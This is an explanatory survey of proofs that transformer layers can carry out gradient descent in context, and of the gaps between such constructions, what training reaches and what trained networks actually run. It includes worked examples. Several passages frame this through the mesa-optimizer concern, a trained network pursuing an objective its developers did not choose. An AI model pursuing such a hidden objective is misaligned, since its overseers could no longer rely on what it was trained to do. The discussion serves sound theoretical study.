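# What existence proofs of optimization inside the forward pass establish about trained networks

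## What the existence proofs say, and three questions they leave apart

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, takes in a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. Since late 2022, several research groups have proved that a transformer can carry out an optimization algorithm on examples in its input during a single run, if its weights, the numbers that training normally sets, have the right values. The best-known results concern gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. These are existence proofs by construction, which means the researchers write down explicit weights and check that a network with those weights runs the algorithm.

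The proofs bear on two debates. One is about how language models pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. The other, in AI safety, is about whether a trained network might itself be an optimizer, with an objective its developers did not choose. Both debates concern trained networks, but the proofs use weights chosen by a theorist. Judging how much the proofs can contribute requires separating some claims that sound alike.

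### Background: transformers, in-context learning, gradient descent

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer as a stack of layers. Each token enters a layer as a vector. In self-attention, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. Softmax turns each token's scores into positive fractions that sum to one, and the layer adds up the values in those proportions. It then adds the total to the token's own vector as an update. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. A forward pass is one run through all the layers with the weights fixed.

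In-context learning is an improvement in predictions that comes from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. It became prominent with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. The model was typically given 10 to 100 solved examples of a task before a new question, with no gradient updates. How language models do this was still an open question in 2026, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box*.

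Gradient descent improves a model by small steps. Take a linear model that predicts a label y from an input x as Wx, and N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). The squared-error loss is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

The gradient of L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so one step of gradient descent moves W the opposite way:

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. When the inputs are single numbers, the transpose drops out and the products are ordinary multiplication.

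*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the vocabulary used in the safety debate. It defines a mesa-optimizer as a trained model that is itself an optimizer, and a mesa-objective as the objective that model pursues. Training selects the model using a different objective, the training loss, and the two objectives can agree on the training data but differ on other inputs. In the paper's example, a developer rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red, and the agent may learn to head for red things instead. The paper's definition of an optimizer requires an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective, and it is debatable whether a gradient step inside a network meets that definition.

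### One attention layer as one gradient step

The simplest construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They changed the standard attention layer only by removing the softmax. This leaves linear self-attention, in which each update is a sum of products. They also assumed joined tokens, where each input shares a token with its label, eⱼ = (xⱼ, yⱼ).

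Under these assumptions, their Proposition 1 is that one can choose the layer's weight matrices so that the layer changes every token as follows:

(xⱼ, yⱼ) → (xⱼ, yⱼ − ΔW xⱼ)

The ΔW in this formula is exactly the gradient step above, taken from some starting weight W₀. The layer never stores the improved weight W₀ + ΔW anywhere. The step appears as a shift in the labels, which comes to the same thing, because the new model's error on an old label equals the old model's error on a shifted one:

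(W₀ + ΔW) x − y = W₀ x − (y − ΔW x)

The matrices themselves are short. The key and query matrices keep a token's input and discard its label. The value matrix turns a context token into the starting model's error on it, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ. Attention multiplies each error by the dot product of xᵢ with xⱼ and adds up the results, and a final projection matrix scales the sum by η/N. That is the gradient formula applied to xⱼ, with its sign reversed. The query token, which holds the input whose label the network has to predict, starts with −W₀x in its label entry and ends with −(W₀ + ΔW)x. Multiplying by −1 gives the prediction. If the starting weight is 0, the prediction reduces to

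(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query)

and in this form the result has reached general treatments of deep learning theory such as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

The two calculations give the same result in a small example. The prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to predict the label for input 3. Each label is twice its input, so the correct answer is 6. The weight starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1.

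- Gradient descent: the step is ΔW = (0.1/2)(2·1 + 4·2) = 0.5. The new weight is 0.5, and it predicts 0.5 · 3 = 1.5.
- Linear self-attention: the sum is (0.1/2)(2·1·3 + 4·2·3) = 0.05 · 30 = 1.5. (In the network the label entry holds −1.5 until the final change of sign.)

The prediction of 1.5 is still far from 6, as expected after a single short step. The loss on the two examples falls from 5 to about 2.8. The layer also subtracts the predictions made with the weight 0.5 from the labels in the context, changing them from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 3. A second layer of the same kind can therefore take the next step. As long as the query token stays out of the sum, that layer adds (0.1/2)(1.5·1·3 + 3·2·3) = 1.125 and brings the prediction to 2.625. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same prediction, since its second step moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.875, and 0.875 · 3 = 2.625. In this way, K layers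 can perform K steps.

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general construction. Each layer multiplies the gradient by its own fixed matrix before taking the step, which is called preconditioning. Plain gradient descent is the special case in which the matrix only rescales the gradient.

Working in parallel with von Oswald's group, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, proved a similar theorem for a transformer with softmax and feed-forward parts. A constant number of layers, with vectors whose size grows in proportion to the input dimension d, is enough for one gradient step on one example. In a less often cited result, they proved that with vectors whose size grows as d², a transformer can perform one update of closed-form ridge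 regression, which reaches the solution through a matrix inverse rather than gradient steps. The same architecture can therefore implement at least two quite different algorithms for the same problem, and neither theorem gives a reason to expect one over the other in a trained network. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledged this limit, describing their results as bounds on what is enough to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm.

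### Three claims with different quantifiers

Two section headings in the paper by von Oswald and colleagues differ mainly in a verb. Linear self-attention *can* emulate gradient descent, and trained transformers *do* mimic it. The difference becomes easier to handle once the claims are written as quantified statements about some algorithm A:

- There exist weights such that, on every prompt of a stated form, the forward pass carries out A.
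- Training by a stated procedure, on stated data, reaches weights such that the forward pass carries out A.
- This particular network, with the weights it has now, runs A.

Proposition 1 is a "there exist" statement. Expressivity is the question of whether such a statement is true for a given architecture, and learnability is the question of whether training produces such a network. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between whether some transformer solves a task and whether training on finite data will find one that does. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "trainability" instead and requires that the search for weights be efficient. Both papers define their terms for solving a task, which is a weaker requirement than running a named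 algorithm. A network can learn to solve regression problems without running gradient descent in its forward pass.

The claim about one particular network raises the question of identifiability, which is whether the available evidence, from the network's outputs or its internals, singles out A as the algorithm it runs. The term comes from statistics. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied it to explanations of neural networks, where an explanation is identifiable if only one explanatory algorithm passes a fixed set of tests. A related use of the term concerns the data rather than the network. *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024) says that work on expressivity often neglects how a network learns a solution, and rarely discusses whether the dataset is rich enough to determine the function one hopes to capture.

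A toy network with two adjustable numbers, p and q, is enough to show that expressivity settles neither learnability nor identifiability. Let every prompt contain two examples, and let the network predict

p · (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂) · x_query + q · x_query

The p term is the attention sum from the worked example, and the q term is a direct path from the query's input to the output. With p = 0.05 and q = 0, the network takes one gradient step with learning rate 0.1, so the existence claim is true.

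Suppose we train this network on prompts that all follow the rule y = 2x, with inputs that vary from prompt to prompt. Only the setting p = 0, q = 2 gives the right answer every time. The squared error is a bowl-shaped function of p and q, so gradient descent with a small enough step size will converge to that setting. The trained network then doesn't use the examples in its prompt. Suppose instead that each prompt has its own slope, drawn independently of the inputs and equally likely to be positive or negative. The average error is now lowest at q = 0 and some positive p, which is a gradient step whose learning rate depends on the spread of the inputs. The architecture and the existence proof are the same in both cases, but only the second set of training data produces a network that takes a gradient step.

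As for identifiability, suppose someone receives a trained copy of the toy network without knowing p and q, and it outputs 1.5 on the prompt from the worked example. The gradient step gives this output, but so does every other pair with 30p + 3q = 1.5, including p = 0, q = 0.5, which halves the query regardless of the examples. A second prompt with doubled labels, (1, 4) and (2, 8), distinguishes the gradient step from the halving network, because the gradient step now gives 3 while the halving network still gives 1.5.

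More prompts do not always help, though. The p term is a gradient step from weight 0, but it is also a sum of labels, each scaled by how well its input matches the query. Von Oswald and colleagues point out the close link to kernel smoothing, a family of statistical methods that predict in roughly that way. The two descriptions agree on every prompt because they describe the same arithmetic. Hubinger and colleagues hold that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. If they are right, no number of matching outputs could establish by itself that a network is an optimizer.

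Real networks show both gaps. The standard example for learnability is parity, the task of telling whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A known construction computes parity with a transformer, but Hampe and colleagues report that successful training has so far required carefully designed curricula in several stages. *Differentiable Horn Programs*, a 2026 paper on networks that apply logical rules, proves that suitable weights exist but states that it has not shown that gradient descent converges to them. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent ended far from those weights. For identifiability, Méloux and colleagues trained a very small network to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) and found that two incompatible algorithms both got perfect scores on their causal tests.

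A proof that no weights can perform a task also rules out learning it, since training cannot reach weights that do not exist, whereas a construction only leaves learning possible. Altabaa and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of small transformers and large language models. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. They attribute this partly to handcrafted constructions that training has no guarantee of finding. The difference in accuracy is an imperfect measure of how far to trust constructions, because some of the "easy" predictions rested only on the absence of a known obstacle. A "hard" prediction can also be correct for the wrong reason. Their transformers failed to fit even the training data on parity, which suggests a problem with optimization rather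 than the limit on expressivity that several of the theories assume.

Some theorems prove more than expressivity but less than learnability. Ahn and colleagues proved that, for a single layer of linear self-attention trained on random regression problems, weights that carry out one preconditioned gradient step achieve the lowest possible training loss. This ties the construction to the training objective, unlike a bare existence proof, but it doesn't guarantee that training will reach those weights.

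### The same gap for language models

The constructions attracted more notice because people connected them with language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) state this connection as two hypotheses in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* Hypothesis 2, the weaker one, is that for a given well-defined task there exist transformer weights, trained or hand-constructed, with which in-context learning is algorithmically equivalent to gradient descent. Hypothesis 1 is that the equivalence holds for any well-defined task and any weights produced by self-supervised pretraining, which for a language model means learning to predict the next word of ordinary text.

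Shen and colleagues class the results of von Oswald's and Akyürek's groups under Hypothesis 2, which they treat as mainly a matter of expressivity. They ask whether support for it counts as even partial support for Hypothesis 1, and answer that the capacity to simulate gradient descent does not immediately imply that real models do so. Part of their reasoning is that the experiments accompanying the proofs train a transformer only on sequences of input-label pairs from one family of problems, such as linear regression, and then test it on the same family. Web text has no such constant format and isn't written to teach in-context learning.

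The objection is sound, although Hypothesis 2 groups two different kinds of evidence. Weights that a theorist wrote down support only an existence claim. A small transformer that arrives at similar weights after training on regression problems supports the much stronger claim that such weights can be learned with that procedure and that data. It still leaves open what happens when the data is text.

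Hypothesis 1 covers every pretrained model and every task, so a single model that departs from gradient descent on a single task refutes it. Only an impossibility proof could refute Hypothesis 2. Shen and colleagues concede that Hypothesis 1 may be too strong and that a more reasonable version would restrict the tasks or the number of examples. They left it general because they did not know what the restrictions should be.

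Many intermediate claims lie between the two hypotheses, for example that some pretrained models approximate gradient steps on some kinds of task. Von Oswald and colleagues conjectured that when transformers train on autoregressive tasks, where the model predicts each next element of a sequence, their in-context learning works by gradient-based optimization of a loss built from the prompt. This conjecture is closer to the stronger hypothesis, though they also wrote that they expected their findings on linear self-attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Proposition 1 holds whether or not the conjecture is true, so support for the conjecture has to come from results about training and from measurements on particular networks.

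## What the constructions assume about tokens, attention and arithmetic

Proposition 1 holds for a network that differs from a working language model in its input format, attention layers and arithmetic. Some of these differences only shorten the proof and can be avoided with a longer construction, while others make the match with gradient descent exact.

### Pairing each input with its label

Each term of the gradient is the product of an example's error and the same example's input. An attention layer pairs a value only with the key of the same token, so the proof assumes that each token contains both xᵢ and yᵢ. If they are in alternating tokens instead, the token for yᵢ contains no information about xᵢ, and a single layer never forms their product.

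Von Oswald and colleagues fix this in Proposition 3 by putting a copying layer first. Each token carries a position code, a vector with a 1 in the slot for its place in the prompt and 0 elsewhere. The key matrix extracts a token's own code, and the query matrix produces the code of the next place. The dot product of query and key is then 1 for the next token and 0 for all others, so the layer copies each label into the input token before it, overwriting that token's position code. This produces joined tokens, which the layer from Proposition 1 can then process.

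The repair requires wider vectors for longer prompts, because position codes need one slot per position. The label tokens also fetch part of the input that comes after them, and a further layer has to blank them out. The proof treats the selection as unaffected by softmax, but softmax gives a score of 1 only about 12% of the attention when the other twenty scores are 0. The queries must be much larger for the copy to be nearly exact.

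An input token also has to attend to its label, which comes later in the sequence. Most language models prevent this with a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Akyürek and colleagues wrote their construction for causal transformers, so the label's token copies the input before it instead.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on alternating tokens. It matched the loss of one gradient step, not two, as one would expect if the first layer uses its capacity for copying. Shortly before the loss fell to that level, the first layer's output for each token became sensitive to the next token but remained independent of the others. Training took about ten times longer than with joined tokens, and the time varied widely between random starting points. Training failed when both layers used linear attention and worked only when the first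 layer used softmax. Proposition 3 also covers linear attention, so the linear network could have implemented the copying step, but training did not produce the necessary weights.

### When the prompt is text

Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and ends with an unlabeled review. Proposition 1 assumes one vector of fixed length for each example, a numerical label, and a roughly linear relation between the two. The prompt supplies none of these. Earlier layers would have to find where each review ends, compress it into one vector and place its label beside that vector. The copying layer doesn't help, because it only fetches a label from a fixed distance, and reviews vary in length.

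Proposition 2 of the same paper addresses part of this gap. If a feed-forward network m transforms the tokens first, there are weights with which the attention layer takes a gradient step on the error of W m(x) instead of Wx. The task then only has to be linear in the transformed inputs. But a feed-forward network works on one token at a time, so it cannot combine the tokens of a review, and the proposition does not guarantee that a suitable m exists for a given task. If earlier layers combined the tokens and produced suitable features, they would do much of what makes in-context learning on text impressive, and the gradient step would be a small last stage.

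Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that in language any two tokens, adjacent or not, could serve as an input and its label. This gives the network pairs to learn from but leaves open which pairs a trained model would form. The assumption that labels are numbers is easier to drop. *Softmax ≥ Linear*, a 2025 paper on in-context classification, treats attention as a gradient step on cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among categories.

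Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, object to the reliance on linear attention, regression tasks and joined tokens, and prove an equivalence that needs none of them. One can write the exponential inside softmax as a dot product, exp(k · q) = φ(k) · φ(q), for a suitable transformation φ. The output of a softmax attention layer then equals the prediction of a second model, Wφ(q), after one gradient step. The keys kᵢ of the context tokens provide this model's training inputs, and their values vᵢ act as labels. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

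L(W) = −Σᵢ vᵢ · W φ(kᵢ)

This loss rewards outputs that point in the same direction as the labels. Unlike a squared error, it has a gradient that does not depend on W, so the step is the same however good the current predictions are. It also generally has no minimum, since it keeps falling as W grows in the right direction. The theorem assumes nothing about the attention weights, so it holds for random ones. It shows that one can always describe a softmax layer as a gradient step on some loss, so it cannot be evidence that training has produced an optimizer.

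### Removing softmax

When a model takes one gradient step from zero weights, an example gets a negative coefficient in the prediction if its input has a negative dot product with the query input. Softmax allows only positive coefficients, so the proof of Proposition 1 removes the softmax.

A second attention head, which is another attention computation in the same layer with its own matrices, can remove most of the error that softmax introduces. When the scores sᵢ are small, softmax gives example i a weight of about (1 + sᵢ − s̄)/N, where s̄ is the average score. If the second head uses the same scores with the opposite sign and the layer subtracts its output, the constant part cancels and leaves 2(sᵢ − s̄)/N. Von Oswald and colleagues give a similar argument, but they absorb softmax's denominator into the other matrices and so lose the s̄ term. That term is negligible when the inputs average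 about zero, as they roughly did in their experiments.

It does matter in the worked example from the previous section, with examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a query of 3. Gradient descent weights the two labels in the ratio 3 to 6. The two softmax heads weight them in the ratio −1.5 to 1.5, as a gradient step would if the average input were first subtracted from each input.

In experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, a trained softmax layer with one head could not match a gradient step in any setting they tried. A second head closed most of the gap, and the two heads had learned largely opposite scores, as the argument predicts. More heads can improve the approximation further. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) proves that multi-head softmax attention can approximate gradient descent on convex losses of a linear model, so softmax does not have to be removed if an approximation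 is enough.

Keeping softmax can also change which algorithm the layer runs. In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, a linear attention layer takes a step of ordinary gradient descent, while a softmax layer takes a step of kernel gradient descent, which gives nearby examples more weight than distant ones. The softmax layer did better on a synthetic classification task.

### The query token and the length of the prompt

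Proposition 1 leaves the query token out of the keys and values, so the gradient step depends only on the examples. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that the query token can be included if the starting weight is close to 0, because the token then adds almost nothing to the sum. This works for the first layer. After that, the query's label entry holds the negative of the current prediction, and the next layer's sum includes the query as one more example with that label. In the worked example, the second layer would use (3, −1.5) as a third example, and the prediction would reach 1.95 instead of 2.625.

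A causal mask would not prevent this, since a token can still attend to itself. The mask also gives early examples a gradient based on only part of the data. In the worked example, the first label would change from 2 to 1.9 instead of 1.5, because its token cannot attend to the second example. Even with the query excluded, the second layer would then arrive at 2.685. Ren and Liu cite work that likens causal linear attention to online gradient descent, which updates on one example after another. So the masked computation still resembles gradient descent, but it is not the algorithm in the proposition.

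The constructed weights depend on the number of examples, N, through the factor η/N in the projection matrix. These weights stay fixed, but prompts vary in length. In the worked example, the layer's factor is 0.1/2 = 0.05. If the prompt lists the same two examples twice, the layer's sum doubles and it predicts 3, while gradient descent with learning rate 0.1 still predicts 1.5. With 16 such examples, the implied weight is 4. The correct value is 2 and the starting weight was 0, so the loss is the same as before the step, and any more examples would make it higher.

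The layer still takes an exact gradient step at every prompt length. The objection is that its learning rate grows in proportion to N. Most of the experiments by von Oswald and colleagues avoided this problem because they used prompts with exactly ten examples.

Softmax removes much of the difficulty because its weights sum to one at any context length, so they already contain a factor of about 1/N. To be exact, the proof removes this normalization and has to put N into the weights by hand. *Softmax ≥ Linear* finds that a softmax layer's learning rate adapts to the context, and counts this among the main reasons for softmax's advantage over linear attention. The construction by Akyürek and colleagues avoids N by taking each step on a single example, so one pass over the data requires a number of layers proportional to the number of examples.

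### Keeping the standard parts

Standard transformers also contain LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The constructions with joined tokens usually leave it out because it erases the sizes that regression depends on. LayerNorm turns both (1, 2) and (2, 4) into (−1, 1), so the two tokens in the worked example become identical, though wider tokens lose less information. Von Oswald and colleagues found that linear attention with LayerNorm performed worse than gradient descent and matched it less closely.

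Akyürek and colleagues keep softmax, feed-forward networks and LayerNorm all at once, and their appendix shows what this costs. Position codes fix in advance which token attends to which, and "sufficiently large" constants sharpen the attention until it selects a single token. LayerNorm gets in the way of most operations and has to be bypassed with suitable weights, although the construction also uses it for division. Multiplication is harder, because a standard feed-forward network has no operation that multiplies two stored numbers. The authors approximate it with GeLU, a smooth nonlinear function common in transformers:

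xy ≈ √(π/2) · (GeLU(x + y) − GeLU(x) − GeLU(y))

For x = y = 0.1 this gives 0.0099, close to the correct 0.01, but for x = y = 1 it gives 0.34 instead of 1. The construction therefore scales the numbers down before multiplying and scales the result back up afterwards. With real numbers, this can make the error as small as desired, provided the inputs stay within a known range.

### Real numbers and floating point

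Floating-point formats keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps between two and three. Rounding limits the accuracy of the GeLU trick, which subtracts nearly equal numbers. If the construction shrinks inputs of about 1 to thousandths, the formula is accurate to about one part in a million, but rounding in the 32-bit format can introduce an error of about one part in ten thousand.

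Gradient descent has a similar problem because it approaches a solution through smaller and smaller corrections. In the worked example, each layer's correction is three quarters of the one before. If the network stored its running prediction in bfloat16, after about 16 layers the corrections would be too small to change it after rounding, and the prediction would stay a few hundredths short of 6.

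Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, measured how accurately trained transformers solve least squares problems. Earlier studies had mostly used noisy or underdetermined regression problems and compared transformers with the best statistical estimate. Liu and colleagues used problems with an exact answer, in which the network receives a 20×5 matrix A and a vector b = Ax and has to recover x. They looked for two properties of a numerical algorithm: accuracy close to the limit of the number format (a mean squared error of around 10⁻¹⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic), and equally good performance on problems unlike those in training.

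In standard transformers trained with up to 64 layers, adding layers at first reduced the error faster than adding steps of gradient descent did. The gains then faded, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers, and the error stalled near 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent kept improving until it reached the precision limit of the number format, at an error almost a million times smaller.

The second test used a 12-layer transformer and larger solution vectors x, which made b larger too, but kept the matrices as they were in training. Scaling x by a factor of ten raised the transformer's squared error by a factor of 10⁸. The result of running gradient descent from zero for a fixed number of steps is linear in b, so its squared error would rise only a hundredfold, apart from rounding. The transformer had learned something that depends much more on the training range than gradient descent does.

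To find the cause, Liu and colleagues split gradient descent into three operations: moving data between positions, applying a fixed linear map, and multiplying stored numbers. Two-layer transformers learned the first two with errors around 10⁻⁸, but even eight-layer transformers had errors of about 10⁻⁶ on multiplication. More heads, wider layers and larger feed-forward networks helped little, and training for a thousand times as many steps reduced the error by a factor of only 100 to 1,000.

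A single layer of softmax attention with one head provably cannot compute the square of its inputs exactly for all inputs. Its output is an average of values that are linear functions of the inputs, so the output can grow no faster than linearly, while a square grows quadratically.

This growth argument also applies beyond the theorem. The outputs of additional heads, the usual feed-forward networks and LayerNorm also grow at most linearly, and so do those of any stack of them. A standard transformer of any fixed depth therefore cannot square every real number exactly. It also cannot take an exact gradient step on every prompt, because the prediction contains products such as yᵢ(xᵢ · x_query). The construction by Akyürek and colleagues is consistent with this because its multiplication is approximate.

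Linear attention avoids this obstacle because it consists entirely of additions and multiplications. Liu and colleagues call such architectures polynomial. They worked mainly with BaseConv, which mixes information across positions by convolution and then multiplies two versions of its input entry by entry. They wrote down weights that make BaseConv carry out gradient descent, and the resulting 100-layer network reached an error of about 10⁻¹³ on a real computer. So rounding alone does not stop a construction from working if the architecture can multiply. With D unknowns, their constructions need an internal state that grows as D² with a causal mask and as D without one, and they proved that neither growth rate can be improved.

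When Liu and colleagues replaced softmax attention with BaseConv and trained in the standard way, the error stayed around 10⁻⁵, even though weights with far lower error exist. They traced much of this error to noise in the training gradients, which they estimated from small random batches of problems. To address this, they adjusted the learning rate according to how well the gradients from different batches agreed, and averaged the weight updates over time.

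With this recipe, three-layer BaseConv and linear attention models reached errors of about 10⁻¹³ on an easier task, which was to output the gradient at a current estimate of x. The correct gradient was the training target. The researchers then applied the trained model repeatedly in an outer loop and got errors of about 10⁻¹² on the original problem. The repeated optimization therefore happened outside the network, using an algorithm the researchers chose. The recipe could train a single network to take at most four gradient steps at once, with an error of about 10⁻¹⁰. Deeper networks became unstable without LayerNorm, and adding it made the error at least a thousand times larger.

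The two architectures also differed on unfamiliar problems. BaseConv remained accurate when the solution vectors grew, while the linear attention model eventually diverged as its steps were repeated. Proposition 1 guarantees that linear attention can perform an exact gradient step, and the model had learned that step almost perfectly on its training distribution, but it did not generalize as well as gradient descent does.

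Low precision is much less of an obstacle for computations on discrete symbols. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) proves that softmax transformers with rounding can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. The transformer writes intermediate steps as text and reads them back in later forward passes. Its depth and width grow only with the logarithm of the context length. The paper estimates that bfloat16 is enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. The same kind of rounding can break some earlier constructions at short context lengths, even in 32-bit formats.

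Their method keeps every stored number at −1, 0 or 1. After each attention layer, a small feed-forward network moves any value that has drifted by up to a quarter back to the nearest of the three, so rounding errors never build up. The weights of a regression model, however, can take a continuous range of values, and the correcting network would have to grow with the number of values it needs to tell apart. A transformer of this kind could still run gradient descent by simulating a program for it, digit by digit. This would take many forward passes and a long written record, whereas Proposition 1 is about a single pass.

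Brösamle and Eckstein state that their theorems concern expressivity and do not guarantee learnability. They trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by imitating a search algorithm. Six-layer models did poorly on puzzles that needed up to about 16,000 tokens of written steps. Adding two layers fixed the problem, while moving from 16-bit to 32-bit activations made almost no difference, so numerical precision was not what limited the models in this discrete task.

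### Exact and approximate optimization

Whether a proof needs an assumption or is only simplified by it depends on the claim. A proof that the forward pass takes an exact gradient step on every prompt needs real-number arithmetic and cannot add softmax back. If the claim is only a good approximation for inputs within a known range, there are substitutes for joined tokens, linear attention and the missing LayerNorm, though they require extra width or layers, or reduce numerical accuracy. None of these substitutes turns a page of text into input vectors and labels, so for language models the hardest assumption to give up is that the prompt contains a regression problem in a regular format.

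The matrices in Proposition 1 consist mostly of zeros, but dense matrices can compute the same attention scores. The scores depend only on the product of the key and query matrices, so multiplying one of them by any invertible matrix and compensating in the other leaves the scores unchanged. Shen and colleagues found a much smaller share of near-zero weights in pretrained language models than in the construction, and took this as evidence against the construction. Their measurement shows that the models do not contain the matrices in the form given in the proof, but it leaves open whether they contain the algorithm.

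A defender of the constructions can reply to the results on precision that a task may need only approximate optimization. The transformers stalled at a mean squared error of 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a typical error of one ten-thousandth. If the labels in a random 20×5 problem contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, even the exact least-squares solution has a mean squared error of about 7 × 10⁻⁴ for each unknown, some 70,000 times larger. Further digits would be useless for noisy data or for choosing between "positive" and "negative".

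The reply is convincing about accuracy on familiar problems, but it does not explain why the error rose 10⁸-fold when the solutions became ten times larger. Even a rough version of gradient descent would avoid that rise. A claim that a trained transformer approximates gradient descent therefore needs to include a range of inputs and a tolerance. The looser the tolerance, the more rival claims fit the same data.

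## Proofs that training reaches a constructed solution

An existence proof does not mention a training loss. Theorists have since connected the constructions to training with three grades of result:

- A global-minimum result states that the constructed weights minimize the training loss, so no other weights do better.
- An every-minimum result states that all weights with the lowest loss run the algorithm.
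- A convergence result states that a particular training procedure, from particular starting weights, ends at weights that run the algorithm.

A global-minimum result adds to an existence proof by showing that no other weights have a lower loss on the stated data. This excludes cases like the toy network trained only on y = 2x, where other weights had a lower loss than the gradient step. Other weights might still reach the same loss with a different algorithm. An every-minimum result excludes that too, and it applies to any training method that reaches the lowest loss. Only a convergence result establishes that training reaches the lowest loss, and only for one procedure and one kind of initialization. It does not imply an every-minimum result, because the minima that training doesn't reach may implement a different algorithm.

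Nearly all of these proofs use the population loss, which is the average error over infinitely many random prompts, so the network cannot overfit.

### Why a gradient step minimizes the loss

In *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) studied a single layer of linear self-attention in which each token joins an input with its label. They proved that at every global minimum of the training loss, the layer takes one step of gradient descent from zero, with one particular learning rate. In their setup, each prompt has n examples, and each input has d independent standard Gaussian entries. The labels in each prompt come from a new Gaussian weight vector w, plus some noise.

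The layer's prediction has the form v · x_query, where v depends only on the examples. Mahankali and colleagues show that the training loss equals a constant plus the average of ‖v − v_ridge‖², where v_ridge is the ridge regression solution for the prompt, the best possible estimate of w for this data. A single linear attention layer cannot compute the matrix inverse that v_ridge requires. It can only combine the sums Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, Σ yᵢxᵢ and Σ yᵢ² over the examples.

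Symmetry determines which combination is best. If every label in a prompt changes sign, v_ridge changes sign too, but the sums Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and Σ yᵢ² stay the same, so on average they can only add error. That leaves Σ yᵢxᵢ. Since the inputs and w have no preferred direction, stretching this sum in one direction doesn't help, and only its overall scale remains to be chosen. The best combination is therefore v = c Σ yᵢxᵢ, which is a gradient step from zero.

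Without noise, the best multiplier is 1/(n + d + 1), or a learning rate of n/(n + d + 1) in the notation of the first section. With 20 examples and five-dimensional inputs, the learning rate is 20/26, or about 0.77, and the gradient step leaves 6/26 of the squared error, about 23%. This layer can't do better, even though 20 noiseless examples determine the five weights exactly and so allow zero error.

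The calculation also covers networks that are only close to the minimum. Their loss exceeds the minimum by the mean squared difference between their predictions and those of the best gradient step. For this architecture and data, a low enough loss is therefore evidence that the layer's predictions are close to those of that step.

Mahankali and colleagues also used labels generated by a randomly weighted neural network, and the global minimum was still one gradient step on a linear regression loss. The layer cannot use the extra structure, so in this case the algorithm reflects the limits of the architecture more than it reflects the task.

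The distribution of the inputs has a larger effect. Ahn and colleagues allowed inputs with different variances λᵢ along different directions. In their global minimum, the layer multiplies the gradient along direction i by

1 / ( ((n + 1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ )

For very long prompts, this multiplier is 1/λᵢ, the inverse of the variance. For short prompts, the second term makes the step smaller, mostly in directions where the inputs vary little. With 20 examples and variances of 4 and 0.25, the multipliers are about 0.23 and 2.1, compared with inverse variances of 0.25 and 4. The preconditioner is part of the weights, so the trained layer uses information about its training distribution on every prompt.

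### From the lowest loss to convergence

Even for one layer, the loss is not convex in the weights that training adjusts. The toy network multiplied its attention sum by a single number p. In an attention layer, p is the product ab of a value weight a and a key-query weight b. If both weights start at 0, changing either one alone leaves p at 0, so the gradient is zero and the weights never change. If they start with equal sizes and opposite signs, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) shrinks both towards 0, where they stay. If they start at the same small nonzero value, they grow in size together until p reaches its best value.

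Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved convergence from a matrix version of this last starting point. They merged the key and query matrices into one, and the value and projection matrices into another. The merged value matrix starts at zero except for a positive number σ in its label entry. The merged key-query matrix starts at zero except for the block that compares inputs, which is σΘΘᵀ, where ΘΘᵀ has norm 1 and no negative eigenvalues. The proof also puts an upper limit on σ, which is about 0.83 for prompts of 20 examples with five-dimensional standard Gaussian inputs.

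With noiseless labels, gradient flow from this initialization converges to a global minimum where the layer takes one preconditioned gradient step. When the inputs have equal variance in all directions, that step is the plain gradient step described above, with the same learning rate.

The starting weights already contain much of the answer. Multiplying out the matrices gives the initial prediction

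(σ²/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ ΘΘᵀ x_query

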